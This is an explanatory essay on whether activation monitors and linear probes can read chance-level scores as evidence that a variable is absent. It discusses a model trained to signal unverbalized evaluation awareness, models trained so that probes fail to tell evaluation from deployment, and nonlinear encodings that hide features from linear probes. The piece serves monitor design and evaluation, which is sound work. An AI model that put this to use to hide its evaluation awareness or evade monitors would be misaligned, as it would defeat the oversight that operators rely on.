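# Can monitors treat undecodable activations as evidence that information is absent?

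## Probes, monitors and three meanings of absent information

An activation monitor is a program that reads a neural network's internal numbers as it runs and raises an alarm when they match a pattern of concern, such as deception or a harmful request. It usually relies on a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one variable from those numbers. These monitors take little compute and can act before the model has finished doing something harmful. When the probe scores no better than chance, or the monitor raises no alarm, whether we can conclude that the variable is absent depends on what we mean by "absent".

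*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where it looks wrong to conclude that undecodable information is absent. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight language model, to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognises that someone is evaluating it, and not to mention evaluation in its written reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign then labels each prompt. On EvalAwareBench, a benchmark for studying how models recognise tests, the model printed the sign for 11.7% of prompts. A system prompt announcing an evaluation raised the rate to 70.8%, and one denying it lowered the rate to 0.3%, so the sign does depend on whether the model takes itself to be under test. Yet two probes that read the model's internal state just before it began to reason, TH-16 and EA-MM, scored 0.494 and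 0.512 at predicting the sign, where 0.5 is chance. Pushing the internal state one way along the direction that TH-16 reads raised the rate of the sign to 56.4%, and pushing it the other way cut the rate to 0.2%.

Part of this has less dramatic explanations. Donnelly and colleagues fitted the probes on the original model, before the extra training, so the fit included no information about the sign. EA-MM also did much better on WildChat, a collection of real user conversations, where it scored 0.794. And the sign mostly follows cues that make a prompt look like an exam question, and hardly follows cues that its sender has an ulterior purpose, so a probe for evaluation in general may be measuring a somewhat different variable. Still, two other methods recovered some information at the same point on the same benchmark. A method that translates internal states into vocabulary words scored 0.657,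 and a second model trained to answer questions about internal states scored 0.702. Each was the best of about twenty variants, which slightly inflates both scores.

### What a monitor reads

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Activations are the numbers it computes along the way. They change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which training fixes beforehand. In a transformer, the architecture of most current language models, each token position carries one main vector from layer to layer, the residual stream. Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ as

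h′ₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attn(hₗ₋₁)

hₗ = h′ₗ + MLP(h′ₗ)

where h is the residual stream, Attn is attention, and MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. Both components add to the stream, so whatever an early layer writes there remains unless a later layer cancels it.

Attention moves information between positions. Each position multiplies its vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query at the current position with the keys of earlier positions, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the values, scaled by these weights, to the current stream. It stores the keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) points out that an entry in the cache can contribute to every later step. A fact from the first line of a long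 conversation can therefore have no effect for thousands of tokens and then suddenly affect the computation.

*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) reconstructed the cache's keys and values from the residual stream with zero error in six models, so a recording of that stream at every layer and position would also contain everything in the cache. A probe normally reads far less. Donnelly and colleagues tried 11 positions in the text, but each probe read only one layer at one position. If the model stores the variable at another position, the probe never receives it.

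### From probe to alarm

To train a linear probe, a researcher collects activations h for a set of labelled examples and fits

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where W and b are the learned parameters and g converts the result into a prediction, for instance a probability. The fit minimises the error on the labelled examples, and the researcher then scores the probe on examples it was not fitted to. A cheaper recipe skips the fitting: average the activations over positive examples, subtract the average over negative ones, and use the difference as W. TH-16 is a probe of this sort, built from prompts that describe either an evaluation or ordinary use. For a yes-or-no variable, both recipes yield a single direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

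The usual summary of a probe's quality is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives it as

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

where S⁺ is the score of a randomly chosen positive case and S⁻ that of a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a useless one 0.5. Values far below 0.5 also carry information, only with the order reversed. When Donnelly and colleagues switched off the special training of their question-answering model, the same readout scored 0.294 on EvalAwareBench, and flipping its sign would make that 0.706.

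A probe becomes a monitor when an operator adds a threshold and decides what happens above it. The operator sets the threshold on harmless cases to keep the false-alarm rate within a chosen limit. Gao shows how quickly false alarms accumulate when a monitor reads the same task many times. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per reading and ten independent readings, the monitor will interrupt 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of harmless tasks. The operator has to raise the threshold to compensate, and the monitor then misses more true cases. So a monitor can fail to flag a particular case even though its probe ranks cases well overall, because the score was elevated but still below the threshold. This differs from a probe with an AUROC of 0.5, whose scores do not separate the two groups across the whole test set.

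### What "absent" can mean

Suppose a researcher reports that a probe found nothing and that the information is absent. The modest reading is that this reader cannot recover the variable. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the idea exact. Let V be the set of predictors that the reader may use, Y the variable and X the recordings. Then

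H_V(Y|X) = the lowest expected value of −log f\[x](y) that any f in V can reach

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

where ∅ means that the reader sees no recordings at all. The quantity I_V measures how much the recordings help the best permitted predictor. If V contains every possible function, it equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of statistical dependence. If V contains only linear predictors, it can be zero while the mutual information is large. Xu and colleagues illustrate the gap with encrypted messages. The ciphertext still determines the enemy's plans, but a reader without the means to decrypt it learns nothing. Decryption adds no Shannon information and yet creates usable information. The later layers of a network can do the same for a variable that no linear probe could read in the earlier ones.

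A failed probe doesn't even show that no linear reader can recover the information, because the experiment tests only one probe, fitted on a finite sample. *Excess Separability* (2026), summarising a survey by Yonatan Belinkov, calls a negative probe result weak evidence of absence that concerns linear decodability at the chosen extraction point. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) trained models to make probes fail at telling evaluation from deployment. He describes success as reduced accessibility to a specified class of decoders, not as erasure.

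A much stronger meaning of "absent" is that no decoder, however powerful, could recover the variable from these recordings. Failed probes cannot establish this, however many there are, so it takes an argument about the recordings themselves. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) provides one in a study of whether language models represent the routes they do not choose in small text-described worlds. The study includes pairs of worlds in which the model made the same choice and the keys for two unchosen candidates were bit-identical, but the route that continued belonged to one candidate in the first world and to the other in the second. A deterministic decoder that receives only the choice, the candidates and those keys must give the same answer in both worlds, so it can be right at most half the time. The information is therefore provably missing from the keys, but it is still in the model's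 input, because the two prompts differ, and the model may represent the difference somewhere else.

This stronger claim is seldom plausible for complete recordings. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, the vectors a language model computes for a sentence contain as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself. Gao notes that they cannot give an unrestricted reader more information than the full input, because the input determines the activations. In Shannon's terms, then, asking whether a variable is "in the activations" is close to asking whether it is in the text.

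An operator usually wants to know whether the system holds the variable at all and, if it does, whether the variable affects what the system does. These are questions about the system, and no score on recordings can settle them alone. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the difference in causal terms. Decodability is an association between activations and a variable, whereas use is the effect of an intervention. They compare a magnetised iron filing with an ordinary one. The two look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference immediately.

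Activation patching is the basic test of whether a model uses information. A researcher runs the model on one input that has a property and another that lacks it, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second run's output moves towards the first's. If it does, the copied activation contained information that the model uses. If it doesn't, the model may still have a second copy of that information elsewhere. Donnelly and colleagues instead used steering, which adds a fixed direction to the activations at a strength the researcher picks and can put a model into a state it would never reach unaided. Their result shows that the direction can drive the sign, but not whether the model's ordinary recognition of a test uses that direction.

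If a system does not hold a variable, no recording of the system will reveal it and every probe will fail. But a failed probe does not show that the variable is missing from the recording or the system. People still infer absence from failed probes. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, sorted tasks by whether a simple readout could find the answer in a model's activations and whether steering could produce it, and labelled the category where both fail "Information absent". That result shows only that two methods failed. Barez and colleagues list inferring "not encoded" from low probe accuracy among the inappropriate uses of probing.

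The reverse error, taking a decodable variable for one that the model uses, has received far more attention. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which Elazar and colleagues deleted the information a probe had identified and found that probe accuracy need not track how much the model depended on that information. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer with 0.739 accuracy, 37 times chance, on trials where the model gave a wrong one. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions between what could be decoded and what the model used, in an image model that counts objects. A monitor's operator relies on the less studied inference, from "not decodable" to "not there", every time no alarm sounds.

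### Computed and merely derivable values

A further distinction is between what a model has already worked out and what it could work out from facts it has stored. A model told that Alice has a daughter Beth, and that Beth has a daughter Carol, might work out that Alice is Carol's grandmother while reading, or only when asked. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested which happens using a form of patching. They took two prompts that differed only in the first relation (Beth is Alice's daughter in one and her mother in the other) and copied the activations for the second statement from one prompt into the other. If the model had already worked out Carol's relation to Alice, the copied activations would have carried over the relation from the prompt they came from. Across 11 models and 14 kinds of problem, the answers mostly still matched the prompt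 that received the activations. The models had stored the two links separately and combined them when asked. There were exceptions, most visibly in the family-tree problems, where some answers shifted towards the prompt that had supplied the activations.

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) documents the opposite behavior. Given a record in which an order's status is "shipped" and a rule that makes "deny" the right action, the model computes the action while processing the prompt and stores it in the cached keys and values of later punctuation marks and line breaks. When it decides, it uses those cached entries instead of the status field.

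A monitor should interpret a failed probe differently in the two cases. If a probe for "grandmother" scores at chance before the question arrives, the model may not have computed the relation yet. The model could still act on the relation a moment later, since it holds everything needed to derive it. A more powerful probe does not fully solve this problem, because it might find the relation by combining the two stored links itself. Its success would then reflect the probe's computation more than the model's.

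### Working memory and decoding from the brain

Neuroscientists met this problem in studies of working memory well before anyone probed a language model. Working memory is the capacity to keep a small amount of information available for a few seconds in order to use it. In a typical experiment, a person or monkey sees an item, such as a tilted line, waits through a blank interval called the delay period, and then makes a response that depends on the item. Researchers record brain activity during the delay with electrodes, scalp sensors or a scanner, and train a classifier to predict the item from the recordings. They call this decoding, and the classifier is in effect a probe. The problem came up early in this field for two reasons. First, reliably correct responses show that the brain kept the item through the delay, so when a decoder drops to chance halfway through, the researcher knows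 that the brain still held the information. Second, brain recordings are always partial. An electrode reaches few neurons, scalp sensors and scanners blend the signals of a great many, and none of these methods directly measures the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons, where a memory might also be stored. To explain why decoders failed to detect items that people remembered, some researchers proposed that the brain had kept them in briefly altered synapses, without ongoing firing that carried the content. They called this activity-silent storage.

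## How much a silent probe should change one's mind

A neuroscientist whose decoder drops to chance can still check whether the participant answered correctly, but the operator of a monitor seldom has such a check. When the monitor doesn't fire, the operator has only that result to judge how likely it is that the model holds the variable. That judgement depends on how often the monitor would have fired if the variable had been there.

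### The likelihood ratio of silence

Let H be the hypothesis that the variable is present, and p the prior, meaning the probability the operator gives H before consulting the monitor. The monitor's sensitivity s is the probability of an alarm when H is true, and its false-alarm rate f is the probability of an alarm when H is false. Bayes' theorem, written in odds, gives

Pr(H | silence) / Pr(¬H | silence) = \[p / (1 − p)] × \[Pr(silence | H) / Pr(silence | ¬H)]

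where ¬H means that H is false. Silence is just the lack of an alarm, so the last factor, the likelihood ratio of silence, is

LR = (1 − s) / (1 − f)

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were. The closer it comes to 0, the more strongly silence favours absence. Take a prior of 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and a false-alarm rate of 5%. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.70 has a ratio of 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32. Multiplying 1/9 by that gives odds of about 0.035, which is a probability of 3.4%. The same calculation for a better and a worse monitor gives:

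| Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability after silence | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.6% | 68% |
| 0.70 | 0.32 | 3.4% | 61% |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 10% | 10% |

A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.05 fires equally often whether or not the variable is present, so its silence is not evidence either way. In general, silence is evidence of absence only to the extent that the probe would have fired if the variable were present. Alarms from the other two monitors are almost equally strong evidence that the variable is present, yet the odds that it is present after silence are six times lower with the better one. An operator therefore learns little about a monitor's silences from knowing that its alarms are usually right.

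When the false-alarm rate is low, changing it has little direct effect on the ratio. Cutting it from 5% to 1%, for example, only moves the denominator from 0.95 to 0.99. The indirect effect is much larger, because a higher threshold also reduces sensitivity. Suppose the scores of positive and negative cases follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.90. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this monitor catches about 57% of true cases, and silence lowers the 10% prior to 4.8%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it catches only about 30%, and silence lowers the prior only to 7.2%.

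### Why absence of evidence can be evidence of absence

The formula conflicts with the familiar motto that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer traces the motto's earliest known appearance to 1895, when the geologist Thomas Sheppard used it in a dispute over whether glaciers had carried foreign boulders into England. Sheppard credited it to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from absence against a rival theory that the sea had once covered the land. He argued that a sea at that level would have left traces all over the country, and nobody had found any.

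Bell was entitled to both positions, for a reason given in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011). If finding E is more probable when H is true than when H is false, then not finding E is more probable when H is false, and so lowers the probability of H unless that probability was already 0 or 1. The dog's silence in the Sherlock Holmes story is evidence that no stranger passed, because dogs bark more at strangers. For a monitor, this argument requires s to exceed f.

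The proof gives the direction of the change but not its size. Brewer credits the philosopher Elliott Sober with the point that when evidence was unlikely to turn up anyway, its absence is such weak evidence that ignoring it often seems harmless. The motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is therefore strictly false but often a good approximation. For example, palaeontologists believed that the coelacanth had died out in the Cretaceous because the fish was missing from the later fossil record, until someone caught a live one in 1938. Fossilisation is so rare that the gap was only weak evidence of extinction.

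Two of Stephens's qualifications matter for monitors. First, finding nothing is evidence of absence only if someone has looked. If I never inspect the snow around my cabin, I will see no bear tracks whether or not a bear came, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Similarly, a probe that reads one layer at one token position hasn't inspected the other layers or positions. Second, background knowledge can cancel the evidence. Stephens imagines sharing the cabin with a friend who covers up any tracks, in which case clean snow is no evidence that a bear stayed away. An operator faces much the same problem with Santos-Grueiro's models, which were trained to make probes fail, because a sensitivity measured before that training no longer applies after it.

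Brewer thinks that treating silence as evidence of absence can be worthwhile even when the evidence was never likely to turn up. Some geologists infer that plate tectonics began only within the last billion years or so, because certain rocks that they think form only at colliding plates are almost entirely missing from older strata. The inference looks weak because rocks that old rarely survive, but opponents have to explain the gap to answer it, so they have studied how erosion and a hotter Earth might have destroyed the rocks or kept them from forming. Brewer's view seems right as advice on what to investigate. But it gives no reason to be more confident of absence in the meantime, and an operator needs that confidence when deciding whether to let a model continue. A monitor's silence could still be a useful reason for the operator to check whether the monitor could have fired.

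### Why repeated silence stops adding up

Monitors often read the same task many times, but each silent reading counts as fully separate evidence only if misses are independent. If they were, n silent readings would multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio n times. Ten silences from the monitor with a sensitivity of 0.70 would then take a 10% prior to about one in a million.

Misses are often not independent, because whatever caused one may still be there at the next reading. The model may store the variable in a form the probe cannot read, and it may go on storing it that way for the whole task. Let b be the probability, given that the variable is present, that the probe is blind to the format in use. A blind probe fires only at its false-alarm rate. The likelihood ratio of n silent readings is then

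LRₙ = b + (1 − b) × \[(1 − s) / (1 − f)]ⁿ

where s is now the sensitivity when the probe is not blind. As n grows, the second term vanishes and the ratio settles at b. With b = 0.2, no number of silent readings can push it below 0.2, which leaves about 2% of the original 10%. For s = 0.70 and f = 0.05, one silence leaves 4.8%, three leave 2.4% and ten leave 2.2%. A monitor that never missed a readable case would arrive at the same floor after a single reading.

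An ordinary evaluation can miss this. With these numbers, the monitor catches 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 57% of positive readings on average. A test that scores each reading separately gives 57% whether the misses are scattered at random or concentrated in a fifth of the cases. To tell the two apart, the evaluator has to count the cases that the monitor never flags, no matter how many times it reads them.

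Adding a probe with different blind spots helps more than taking more readings from the same one. If a second probe also had a 20% chance of being blind, independently of the first, the floor would fall to 0.04 and the remaining probability to about 0.4%. Such independence is hard to achieve. Two linear probes fitted to the same examples at the same layer will probably be blind to many of the same formats, so the second would add little.

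### Bounding the size of a missed effect

So far, silence has meant that a monitor raises no alarm on one case. The same arithmetic applies when a researcher reports that a probe scored at chance over a whole test set, with statistical power in place of sensitivity and the significance level, often 5%, in place of the false-alarm rate. Power is the probability that the experiment would have given a significant result if there had been an effect of a given size. Stephens suspects that part of the motto's appeal comes from this setting, where nobody can calculate a test's power from its significance. A p-value of 0.18, for example, describes how unusual the data would be if there were no effect, but not how likely the study was to detect a real one.

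Since power depends on the size of the effect, an informative null has to name a size. The usual choice is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the design would catch with a stated probability, commonly 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level it is roughly

MDE ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

where SE is the standard error of the estimate. A researcher can then aim for a conclusion of the form "any effect is smaller than X". The procedure is to fix, before the run, a band of effects too small to matter, and to claim a bounded absence only if the whole confidence interval falls inside it. A non-significant result with an interval that sticks out of the band is only a failure to detect.

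Training a language model on narrowly bad data, such as reckless medical advice, can make it misbehave on unrelated topics. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) edited the weights of such a model to see whether the edit would reduce this general misbehaviour more than it reduced the model's ability to write a bad character on request. The null result concerns the selectivity of an edit rather than a reading of activations, but the same statistics apply to both. The band for a negligible effect was ±0.4σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the measure. The 95% interval ran from −0.334σ to 0.139σ, inside the band, and the minimum detectable effect was 0.335σ. (These figures agree, since the interval's width implies a standard error of about 0.12σ, and 2.8 times that is 0.34σ.) On these numbers, any selectivity is smaller than 0.4σ, but that claim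 failed on another way of counting.

That calculation treated 195 test items as independent, but they came from only 75 prompts. When Nadaf counted prompts instead, as the paper did everywhere else, the interval no longer fitted inside the band. If repeats of a prompt add no independent information, the detectable effect grows by a factor of √(195/75), to about 0.54σ. Nadaf therefore dropped the bound and claimed only that the test had found no effect. The mistake is similar to counting ten null results from a blind probe as ten pieces of evidence. It can be very large, since another of Nadaf's test sets contains 5,200 scored answers to 8 distinct questions.

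Even a well-calculated bound applies only to the methods that produced it. In *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back*, a study of predicting people's responses to sound, Zhang and Yao (2026) report a minimum detectable effect with every null result. None of their methods predicted physiological responses well, but they conclude only that everything they tried had failed, not that the sound lacks the information. Another of their results supports this caution, because their first set of acoustic measurements missed information that the recordings contained. Those measurements predicted how happy a piece of music sounds much less well than they predicted tension or tenderness. Adding 39 measurements of tonal properties such as key and consonance raised the correlation for happiness by 0.132, compared with an average of 0.045 for the other qualities.

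### Positive controls

The minimum detectable effect accounts for sampling error, but it assumes that the instrument would respond to the variable given enough data. Only a positive control can test that assumption. Sion learned this in the study of unchosen routes, which used the open-weight language model Gemma-4-31B-it. The first experiment used 293 pairs of worlds from 200 families, more data than its preregistered plan required. The probe correctly named an intermediate state on the unchosen route in both worlds for 2.0% of pairs, compared with about 2.8% expected from guessing. A baseline using only simple features of the text and the model's choice did so for 19.5%.

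Sion then found that the same probe could not reliably identify states that were printed in the prompt, so its null result was weaker evidence than it looked on its own. The probe represented each candidate by a fixed vector for its label, whatever the context. When Sion replaced those vectors with activations taken where the model processes each label, accuracy at naming the first state on the chosen route rose from near chance to about 0.96. A larger sample would have measured the original probe's failure more precisely without revealing its cause.

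Sion therefore built controls into the redesigned experiment with bit-identical keys. The probe had to identify which of two unchosen candidates continued towards a reward, so chance was 0.5. In the first run it scored 0.479. As a control, it also had to identify the first state on the chosen route from twelve candidates, and there it scored only 0.399, below the required 0.80, so Sion ruled the run inconclusive. For the second run, Sion added training data and picked the layer by performance on this control alone, so that the result of interest could not influence the choice. The probe then scored 0.886 on the control and 0.756 on identifying the continuation of the chosen route. For the unchosen continuation it scored 0.521 (95% interval 0.480 to 0.557, p = 0.18, 141 families).

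This null result is much stronger evidence than the earlier ones. It makes it unlikely that this probe, in this condition, could read the unchosen continuation with an accuracy much above 0.56. It does not rule out small effects. The width of the interval implies a minimum detectable effect of about 0.055, so the test would usually have missed a true accuracy of 0.52. Sion considered a further test on about 600 families and estimated its power at 0.35 for an advantage of 0.02 over chance. With a one-sided significance level of 2.5%, a null from that test would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.975, or 0.67. Someone who gave such an advantage a 50% probability would have lowered it only to 40%. Sion did not run the test and does not claim that the representation is absent.

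A control also has to resemble the target. Naming a state on the chosen route and following that route are related to the task of interest, but the model may represent unchosen routes differently, and Sion warns that passing the controls does not guarantee detection of every form. A closer comparison comes from prompts that place the rules that differ between the paired worlds before the candidates, so that the candidates' activations can reflect them. On these prompts, the probe read the unchosen continuation with an accuracy of 0.703. The probe can evidently detect this kind of content when the rules come first, but this result doesn't show whether it could when the rules come after the candidates.

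Geologists make a similar inference. As Brewer recounts, Robert Stern argues that traces of plate tectonics survive from before and after a long gap, so any traces from the gap would have survived too. Brewer objects that something peculiar to the gap might have destroyed them. The older and younger traces serve as a positive control, but they support Stern's conclusion only if conditions during the gap were similar.

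### Measuring sensitivity with implanted signals

A control that a probe passes easily shows that the probe can detect a strong signal. To learn how weak a signal it can detect, researchers can plant signals of known strength and count how often the probe finds them. Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) did this in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* for image classifiers that vary their computation by image, for example by routing images through different sub-networks. They asked whether the routing reveals more about a classifier's mistakes than its outputs already do. The usual test compares a probe given the outputs and the routing with one given the outputs and a row of zeros in place of the routing.

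They first tested for false alarms. They generated labels from the classifier's confidence alone, so that routing could add nothing, but a small neural-network probe still showed a gain in 308 of 600 evaluations. This happened because the rule for choosing which stage of training to keep used accuracy, while the comparison used the quality of the predicted probabilities (log loss). The rule tended to keep the outputs-only probe from too early a stage. Choosing the stage by log loss removed all 528 false gains across 1,920 evaluations.

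The repaired comparison almost never detected weak signals. Liang and colleagues implanted a signal of about 0.005 nats (a fair coin toss carries 0.69 nats), and the comparison found it in 0 of 20 replicates in each of two settings. At about 0.01 nats, it found the signal in at most 1 of 20. Because the comparison never fired with or without the weaker signal, its silence has an estimated likelihood ratio of 1. Twenty misses in a row are compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 14%, so the ratio might be as low as 0.86, which would still justify only a small change in belief.

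The conditional permutation test did better on the same data. It reshuffles the routing values among images while preserving their estimated relation to the outputs, refits the probe each time, and checks whether the real arrangement gives an unusually large gain. It detected the 0.005-nat signal in 11 of 20 replicates in one setting and 10 of 20 in the other, with 0 and 1 false alarms. Silence from this test is therefore about half as likely when the signal is present as when it is absent, which lowers a 10% prior to roughly 5%. In a larger set of runs, the same test with a linear probe detected a signal of that strength in 191 and 200 of 200 replicates, with 1 and 4 false alarms in 200. Silence there would lower the same prior to about 0.5% or less. So for a signal of the same strength, silence can be almost uninformative or close to conclusive, depending on the procedure.

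Sensitivity is therefore a property of the whole decision rule, including the threshold and any requirement for repeated detections. Liang and colleagues measured it for single tests. For real data they applied a stricter rule, which required the signal to appear on two scores in at least two separately trained copies of a model, but they did not measure how often that rule would detect a signal that was present. Under the stricter rule, they found no signal in 164 of 176 combinations of model family, probe and type of output. Without a measured detection rate, we cannot tell how much those 164 null results should lower the probability that routing carries extra information.

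## How a variable can be present and invisible to a linear probe

A linear probe can fail on every reading because the network stores the variable in a format the probe can't read. Such a format needs only two activations. Let activations a and b each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let y be their product. Then y is +1 when a and b agree and −1 when they differ, so the two activations together determine y exactly.

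| a | b | y = ab | a + b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(−a − b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe computes the score w₁a + w₂b + c. When y is +1, the score is c plus or minus (w₁ + w₂), and when y is −1, it is c plus or minus (w₁ − w₂). Both sets of scores are symmetric around c, so a positive case outranks a negative one exactly as often as the reverse, and the AUROC is 0.5 whatever the weights. Probes are usually fitted with logistic regression, and the slope of its loss at zero weights depends on the averages of ya and yb. Both averages are zero, so the slope is zero there. Because the loss is convex, zero weights are the best fit, and the fitted probe predicts 50% for every case.

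The rule "positive if a + b exceeds 1" gets three of the four rows right, for an accuracy of 75%, although the AUROC of a + b is still 0.5. As a monitor, this rule would have a sensitivity of 0.5 and no false alarms, so a negative result would halve the odds that y is +1. Researchers who report that a linear probe was "at chance" should therefore name the score and say how they chose the weights and the threshold.

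The network's next layer can recover y easily. A ReLU unit, the simplest common kind of artificial neuron, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The last two columns of the table add up to |a + b|, and

ab = |a + b| − 1

so a linear probe that reads these two units is always right. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ran the example with a and b mixed into 64 activations. A linear probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.501. A quadratic probe, which also receives the products of pairs of activations, reached 1.000.

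### Equal means, different covariances

The general result comes from *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023). For a yes-or-no variable, linear predictors do no better than the best constant guess if and only if the activations have the same mean in both classes. If the means are equal, every linear score has the same average in both classes, and under a convex loss, variation around that average can only make the predictions worse. If the means differ, a small weight vector pointing from one to the other improves on the constant guess. The paper's method for deleting a concept from a network's activations makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible.

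The theorem concerns expected loss, and He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that some linear scores can still be useful for ranking. Suppose a score is always 0 for positive cases, and for negative cases it is +1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both classes average 0, but a positive case outranks a negative one only a quarter of the time, so the AUROC is 0.25, or 0.75 with the sign reversed. A fully fitted logistic probe would still output a constant on the data used to equalise the means, giving an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Equalising the means guarantees that result, so it isn't evidence that the erasure works on new data.

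Two classes with equal means can still differ in how their activations vary together. In the product example, the covariance of a and b is +1 when y is +1 and −1 when y is −1. On a plot, the two classes would share a centre and tilt in opposite directions. A quadratic score xᵀAx has the average

tr(AΣ) + μᵀAμ

in a class with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. If the means match and the covariances do not, some choice of A gives the classes different averages. If the covariances match as well, the variable may depend on the product of three activations, which defeats a quadratic probe too. Lee and Kondor tested a series of parity tasks built to need polynomials of degree 2 to 8. For each, a probe one degree too low stayed at chance, and one of the right degree scored between 0.985 and 0.995.

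Sometimes a researcher can make the variable linearly decodable again by splitting the data. Among cases where b is +1, y equals a. He and colleagues found a medical version of this in vectors that image models computed from chest X-rays. They used LEACE to erase information about whether the patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with a collapsed lung. Across all patients, an attacker trying to detect the tube did worse than someone guessing from the diagnosis alone, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

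### Nonlinear codes in trained networks

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* provides a small trained network with a variable that is present but invisible to a linear probe. The network reads a short text and predicts eight yes-or-no features, such as whether the text mentions a food or asks a question. After one of its layers, seven of the features are linearly decodable, but whether the text mentions a country is not. A linear probe for that feature has an AUROC of about 0.49, while a small neural-network probe has one of about 0.99. The network's later layers recover the feature with over 95% accuracy.

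The network stores "country" along the same direction as "food". Texts that mention food lie on one side of zero and other texts lie on the other. Texts that mention a country lie close to zero on either side, and texts that mention no country lie further out. The country and no-country texts therefore have nearly the same mean along this direction but different spreads. Squaring the position gives a good country detector, with an AUROC of about 0.98. BlueDot trained this network for a puzzle, so it provides little evidence about how often such encodings arise in ordinary training.

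Ordinary units do produce the ingredients, however. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, show how a ReLU unit mixes a product into its output. When a and b are +1 or −1, their formula reduces to

ReLU(a + b) = ½(1 + a + b + ab)

so a procedure that deletes the linear trace of b leaves the term ab behind. Fel and colleagues trained a small network while repeatedly deleting the linear trace of an unwanted feature. When they did this at least every ten steps, a linear probe explained no more than 1.4% of the feature's variance, but a neural-network probe explained 99%. The network was still using the feature. Its accuracy was 0.80, whereas a network without the feature could reach at most 0.652. This comes from a single training run of a toy model, though the same pattern of equal means and different covariances appeared in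 an image classifier's encoding of the background behind birds.

Lee and Kondor tested language models on subject-verb agreement, which is by definition a product of two features at two different tokens, since a verb agrees with its subject when both are singular or both are plural. In three small Pythia models, they trained 30 linear probes for each of the two tokens and combined the scores. A linear combination predicted agreement with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.76, while multiplying two weighted sums gave 0.90 to 0.96. This doesn't establish that the models store agreement anywhere, because the multiplication was done outside them. But a model could do it too, since attention compares queries with keys by adding up products of their entries.

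Some variables that matter for safety have the same structure. Lee and Kondor also tried to detect cases where a model complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. The problem in both cases is the mismatch between the prompt's risk and whether the model refuses, not either one alone. A linear combination of a risk score and a refusal score detected the mismatch with an AUROC of 0.906, while a product reader reached 0.976.

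### What computation adds

The product example shows in numbers how Shannon information and usable information come apart. The mutual information between activations X and a variable Y is

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y) is the entropy of Y, the uncertainty about its value, and H(Y|X) is what remains of it for someone who knows X. In the product example, H(Y) is one bit and H(Y|X) is zero, so the two activations together carry one bit about y. Each of them alone carries none. The data-processing inequality states that

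I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

for every function t. The two ReLU units therefore cannot have added any information about y to what a and b already contained.

Usable information, which counts only what a permitted set V of predictors can extract, does not obey this inequality. If V is the set of predictors that logistic regression can fit, the usable information about y is zero bits before the ReLU units and one bit after them. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging V never worsens the best achievable prediction of Y from X. A more expressive probe may therefore find information that a weaker one missed, if there is enough data to train it.

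### When a failed probe bears on use

These definitions give a condition under which failure to decode a variable is evidence that the network doesn't use it. Let X be the activations at some layer, D the rest of the network and O = D(X) its output. Suppose some simple rule g predicts Y from O better than a constant guess would. Then g(D(X)) predicts Y from the activations equally well. If V contains the composed function g∘D, the usable information from X to Y must be above zero. So if V contains g∘D and the usable information is zero, g cannot predict Y from the output better than a constant guess.

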